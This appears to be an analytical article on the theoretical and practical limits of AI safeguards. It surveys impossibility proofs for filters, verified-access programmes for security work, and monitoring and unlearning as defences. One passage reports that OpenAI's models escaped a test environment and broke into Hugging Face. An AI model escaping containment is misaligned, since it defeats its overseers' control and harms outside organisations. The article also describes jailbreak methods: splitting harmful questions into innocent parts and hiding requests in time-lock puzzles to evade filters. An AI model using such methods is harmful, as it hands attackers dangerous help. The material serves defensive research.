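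The theorem covers the worst case, in which attackers know how the guardrail works and can imitate honest users well. Many real attackers meet neither condition. Some state their purpose openly or contradict themselves, and a model that detects this will refuse them. Better judgement of intent can therefore reduce the help attackers get on average, but it doesn't change the worst case.

It also doesn't estimate real-world harm. The attacker value describes how useful an answer is when the user receives it, but an attacker may still lack the skill to use the answer or face a well-defended target. Nobody has to accept a particular set of values, and measuring those values for a real request would mean comparing all the answers a model could give.

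A floor above zero may also be too low to matter. The paper's title says that safeguards based on copyable context can't provide reliable safety, but whether that's true depends on how much help to attackers counts as unsafe. If the useful answers to a request give attackers almost nothing they didn't already have, a developer can set a realistic limit on that help and meet it without verifying anyone.

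The proof doesn't apply when no answer to a request would have a legitimate use, because refusing everyone then deprives honest users of nothing useful and gives attackers nothing. A request for complete instructions on releasing a nerve agent in a city comes close to this. Questions about the underlying chemistry have legitimate uses, since students and safety officers ask them, but an attacker can also collect the answers.

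### Three other proofs

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, studied what attackers can work out from answers that look harmless. They gave an attacking model multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. It broke each question into innocent-looking parts, put those to a larger model protected by filters, and combined the replies. If the attacking model gave the right answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage was

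p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25% to 90% counts as about 1.15. Because of the weighting by p₁, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts for very little, even though the probability has grown ninefold.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, the split questions leaked 0.95 on average in biology, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. They triggered the filters 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry, Mistral's gain from splitting the questions was small enough to be due to chance, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did significantly better with split questions in both subjects.

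Glukhov and colleagues then proved that a defence against this method makes answers less useful to honest users. Suppose a provider limits the leakage from each answer to ε. In the simplest case, k answers can together leak up to kε, so to keep the total below a fixed limit, the provider must make each answer less informative as it allows more questions. One defence they analyse withholds answers at random, which guarantees a limit on leakage but withholds the same share of answers from honest users.

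*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects cannot tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. A filter has to use much less computing power than the model, or a developer might as well use the filter as the model. The proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A fast filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, but the model does and can then follow the request.

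This holds for a model that the researchers designed for the proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often dismissed a weakness as artificial before someone exploited it. The result is a reason to doubt that low-compute input filters can ever catch every harmful prompt, but it doesn't show how often they fail on ordinary models. The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't directly apply to Anthropic's probes, which do.

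In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no such wrapper can simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every output safe.

In the simplest case, prompts lie on a line, with risk rising from left to right and a threshold τ between safe and unsafe. The wrapper leaves every prompt to the left of τ unchanged. Since it can't treat neighbouring prompts very differently, it must also leave the prompt exactly at τ unchanged. The risk of that prompt therefore stays at τ, which isn't below the threshold.

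Letting through a single borderline prompt is not a serious failure. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that risk rises faster near the borderline than the wrapper can reduce it. They checked their proofs by computer, which makes errors of logic unlikely but doesn't establish that real prompts behave like points in a continuous space. They say their theorem doesn't apply to several measures, including safety training, output filters, human review and classifiers that block a request outright, and these make up most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

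Wu and colleagues' theorem is more relevant to commercial guardrails because it covers any method of choosing an answer from the conversation. Its main assumption is that attackers can pass as honest users, and many attackers in Talos's logs did so with a single sentence.

### How accurate a credential has to be

To get below Γ(q) without giving honest users less, a provider needs evidence that attackers can't freely copy. Trusted access means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity or role somebody has verified outside the conversation. The verification has to predict what people will do with the answers. A passport check doesn't help predict this if honest users and attackers pass it equally often, even if passports are hard to forge.

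Wu and colleagues express the requirement as

β + d + η ≥ Γ(q).

Here β is the most help the provider is willing to give attackers. The term d measures how differently the credential is distributed among honest users and attackers, from 0 if it doesn't separate them at all to 1 if it separates them perfectly. The last term, η, allows for attackers who imitate the rest of an honest user's behaviour imperfectly.

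In the example, suppose the provider wants honest users to get 0.7 and attackers at most 0.1, and attackers can copy everything except the credential, so η = 0. Since Γ(0.7) = 0.3, the credential needs a d of at least 0.2. The best possible guess about a user based on the credential alone has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on honest users and on attackers) of

(1 + d) / 2 = (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 60%.

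This may sound like a low bar, since guessing at random would achieve 50%, and meeting it is necessary but not sufficient. A credential that just meets it can fall well short of what is needed. Suppose every honest user has a credential, 80% of attackers manage to get one, and the provider refuses everyone else. Then d is 0.2, as required. Honest users get the root-cause analysis, but so do 80% of attackers, so the average help across all attackers is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

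Under this arrangement, the provider meets its limit of 0.1 only if at most a third of attackers can get the credential, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 83%. To give attackers no help at all, the provider would need a credential that enough honest users hold and no attacker can get.

### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify people who do security work and then relax some guardrails for them. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company had a single level of access until October 2026, when it introduced three.

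| Level of access | Who can apply | What it mainly unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but usually not on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals for authorised attack tests, including on the newest models, and some specialised security models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
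| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their business registration. Applicants also describe their security work. For Red Team Access, organisations must provide stronger evidence, such as professional accreditation, staff with recognised certificates or a recent test report. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

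OpenAI publishes fewer details of its checks. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Approval has no effect until an administrator enables access and the user or their software selects Daybreak for a request. A verified tester can therefore keep the normal guardrails for everyday work.

Neither company removes every guardrail. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every access level, along with any request that states malicious intent. Its biology safeguards also stay in place. This fits Wu and colleagues' advice to use a credential alongside existing safeguards, since checking the text of a request still helps catch careless attackers and requests that no verified professional should make.

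The programmes now control access to some of the most capable security models. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as serious. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

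These results, which come from OpenAI, show why defenders want access and why attackers would too, but they don't show that verification keeps attackers out. Testing that would require counting how many attackers apply, how many succeed, and how often approved accounts take part in misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic give no such figures in their descriptions of the programmes, so outsiders can't estimate d. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part, but that number doesn't measure how well the checks work.

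Restricted access can be useful even if it only delays attackers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Anthropic first released its Mythos models to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. This gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers could get similar models. The head start has lasting value only for flaws that defenders fix, so repairing them quickly matters as much as keeping the model secret.

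### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A credential proves that an account belongs to an approved user, but someone else may be using the account. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which covers AI agents on supercomputers, describes how an attack that uses valid credentials can be hard to distinguish from normal work, because the agent has permission for each action and its behaviour still broadly fits its assigned role.

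Both companies therefore require members to protect their accounts. Anthropic requires multi-factor login and is phasing out long-lasting access keys, which a thief could keep using. OpenAI makes individual applicants set up extra account security, and organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber in their own software only from network addresses they have registered. These measures matter more than they would for an ordinary account, because someone who steals a member's credentials would face fewer refusals.

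Account security can't stop a dishonest member from misusing their own access. A licensed tester can attack a company that never hired them, using the same requests as in their paid work. Anthropic requires companies with their own test teams to confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future behaviour that the model usually can't check when a request arrives. The higher levels also require background checks, which may exclude people with a known history but can't identify someone who turns to crime later.

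Verification still changes a dishonest member's incentives. Anthropic knows who the applicant is, can keep records of what they ask, and can withdraw access at any time. A banned member can't replace a verified identity as easily as an email address. The virology reseller that regained access to Claude within days of a ban would presumably have found that harder if every account had required a new business check.

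### Privacy and exclusion

Keeping records helps a provider catch dishonest members, but it also exposes honest members' confidential information. Anthropic requires data retention for most participants so that it can look for misuse, but exempts some organisations. People who investigate break-ins often handle passwords, customer data and evidence of embarrassing mistakes, and their contracts may forbid them to share this material. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control. Wu and colleagues cite work on anonymous tokens, which could let people prove they are authorised without revealing who they are, though a provider would then need another way to connect misuse to a member.

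Verification also leaves out people who do legitimate work without the right paperwork. Independent researchers can get Daybreak Blue or Defense Access but can't normally apply for the higher levels. Small testing firms without an established accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access, but among other conditions they need two certified testers and at least a year of registration, so a new firm would have to wait even if its staff were excellent.

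The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Attackers don't need permission to download such a model, and Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude this situation from their theorem. If an open model can already produce the root-cause analysis in the example, restricting that answer on a commercial model mainly inconveniences honest users. Restricting the full exploit may still be worthwhile if no open model can write it. Providers therefore have to revise their restrictions as open models improve.

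### A refusal during a break-in

Judging security work by its text can delay investigators, as a refusal did after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An attacker could paste in the same evidence and ask how the attack works in order to reuse it.

The intruders in this case were OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, according to The Vanguard USA's report on the safeguards OpenAI added afterwards. A refusal delayed the people investigating the break-in, though none had prevented it.

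Verified access suits this problem well. Incident response and malware analysis are among the main purposes of Defense Access, and a company can prove its role in its own investigation with evidence from outside the chat. But the company needs approval before the emergency, because Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is slow when an intruder may still be in the network. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work after approval.

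A provider could keep an emergency route for victims of a break-in, but attackers would try to use it too. The provider could make this harder by contacting the victim company through a number or address already on file. Investigators could also run an open-weight model on their own machines as a backup, if it was good enough. The lack of guardrails that makes open models dangerous can help a defender, and running one locally would keep the evidence private.

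### Monitoring an account over time

Providers can also rely less on what users say about themselves and more on the help those users accumulate. *Magnet* (2026) tracks how separate pieces of help across sessions add up to a harmful capability. One of its case studies divides a phishing attack into five tasks, some presented as ordinary office or programming work, and uses a checklist to measure how much of a working attack the user has obtained by the end.

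This kind of monitoring targets split tasks like those in Anthropic's espionage case. It also makes opening a new session less useful to an attacker, since the provider can connect sessions even when the model has no access to earlier ones. Editing the conversation record doesn't help the attacker if the provider keeps its own log of each request.

The theorem still applies to monitoring that just looks at more text. A paid tester may gather the same pieces for an approved exercise as a criminal does for a real attack. If the attacker can copy a tester's whole history, the provider has to treat both accounts the same way. In practice, a long and convincing history takes time and money to build, even when the imitation is perfect.

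A monitor can do better when it learns how an answer was used. Complaints from victims, traces of an attack that lead back to an account, and the discovery of a tool on someone else's server are all evidence that the attacker doesn't control. This evidence arrives too late to prevent the first harm. But if each session gives an attacker 0.3 units of help, closing the account after three sessions instead of 30 reduces the total from 9 units to 0.9.

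The attacker can respond by splitting the work across several accounts or several companies' models. Identity checks make it harder to open several accounts. To catch someone using several companies' models, the companies would have to share information about suspicious users, which would create further privacy problems and might spread one company's mistaken ban to all of them.

### Changing what the model can give

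A developer can also limit what a model is able to answer. Wu and colleagues mention research on removing knowledge from a trained model, filtering the data a model learns from, and training models in modules so that a provider can control who gets which capability. If a model never learned how to do something, rewording the request or deleting a refusal from the conversation won't supply that knowledge. Unlike a classifier on a company's server, this protection can also remain in place when the model's weights are released. A determined user might still train the model further or supply the missing information in the conversation.

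Removing an answer doesn't reduce the help attackers get from the other answers. In the example, a model that can't write full exploits gives attackers at most 0.3 instead of 0.95. Honest testers can no longer get more than 0.7, and giving them 0.7 still means giving attackers 0.3.

Removing the wrong answer can even make matters worse. If the model could no longer analyse root causes but could still write exploits, the cheapest way to reach 0.7 would be to give half of users risk-reduction advice and the other half a full exploit. Attackers would then get

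0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525,

compared with 0.3 before. A developer who blocks moderately risky answers while leaving highly risky ones within reach may therefore increase the danger of keeping the model useful.

Adding a better answer has the opposite effect. Suppose the model learned to write a tested repair for the flaw, with a legitimate value of 0.7 and an attacker value of 0.15. The minimum help an attacker could get at that target would halve, without checking who was asking. This is the theoretical case for the safer tasks that Uppaal and colleagues recommend. Such an answer may not exist for every request, since a repair often reveals where the flaw was, and testers sometimes need a working exploit to prove a flaw is real.

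Removal is most attractive where few people have a legitimate need for the knowledge, as with the details of making a biological weapon. It is much harder to justify for computer security, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. A model without that skill would be of little use to the defenders OpenAI and Anthropic are verifying.
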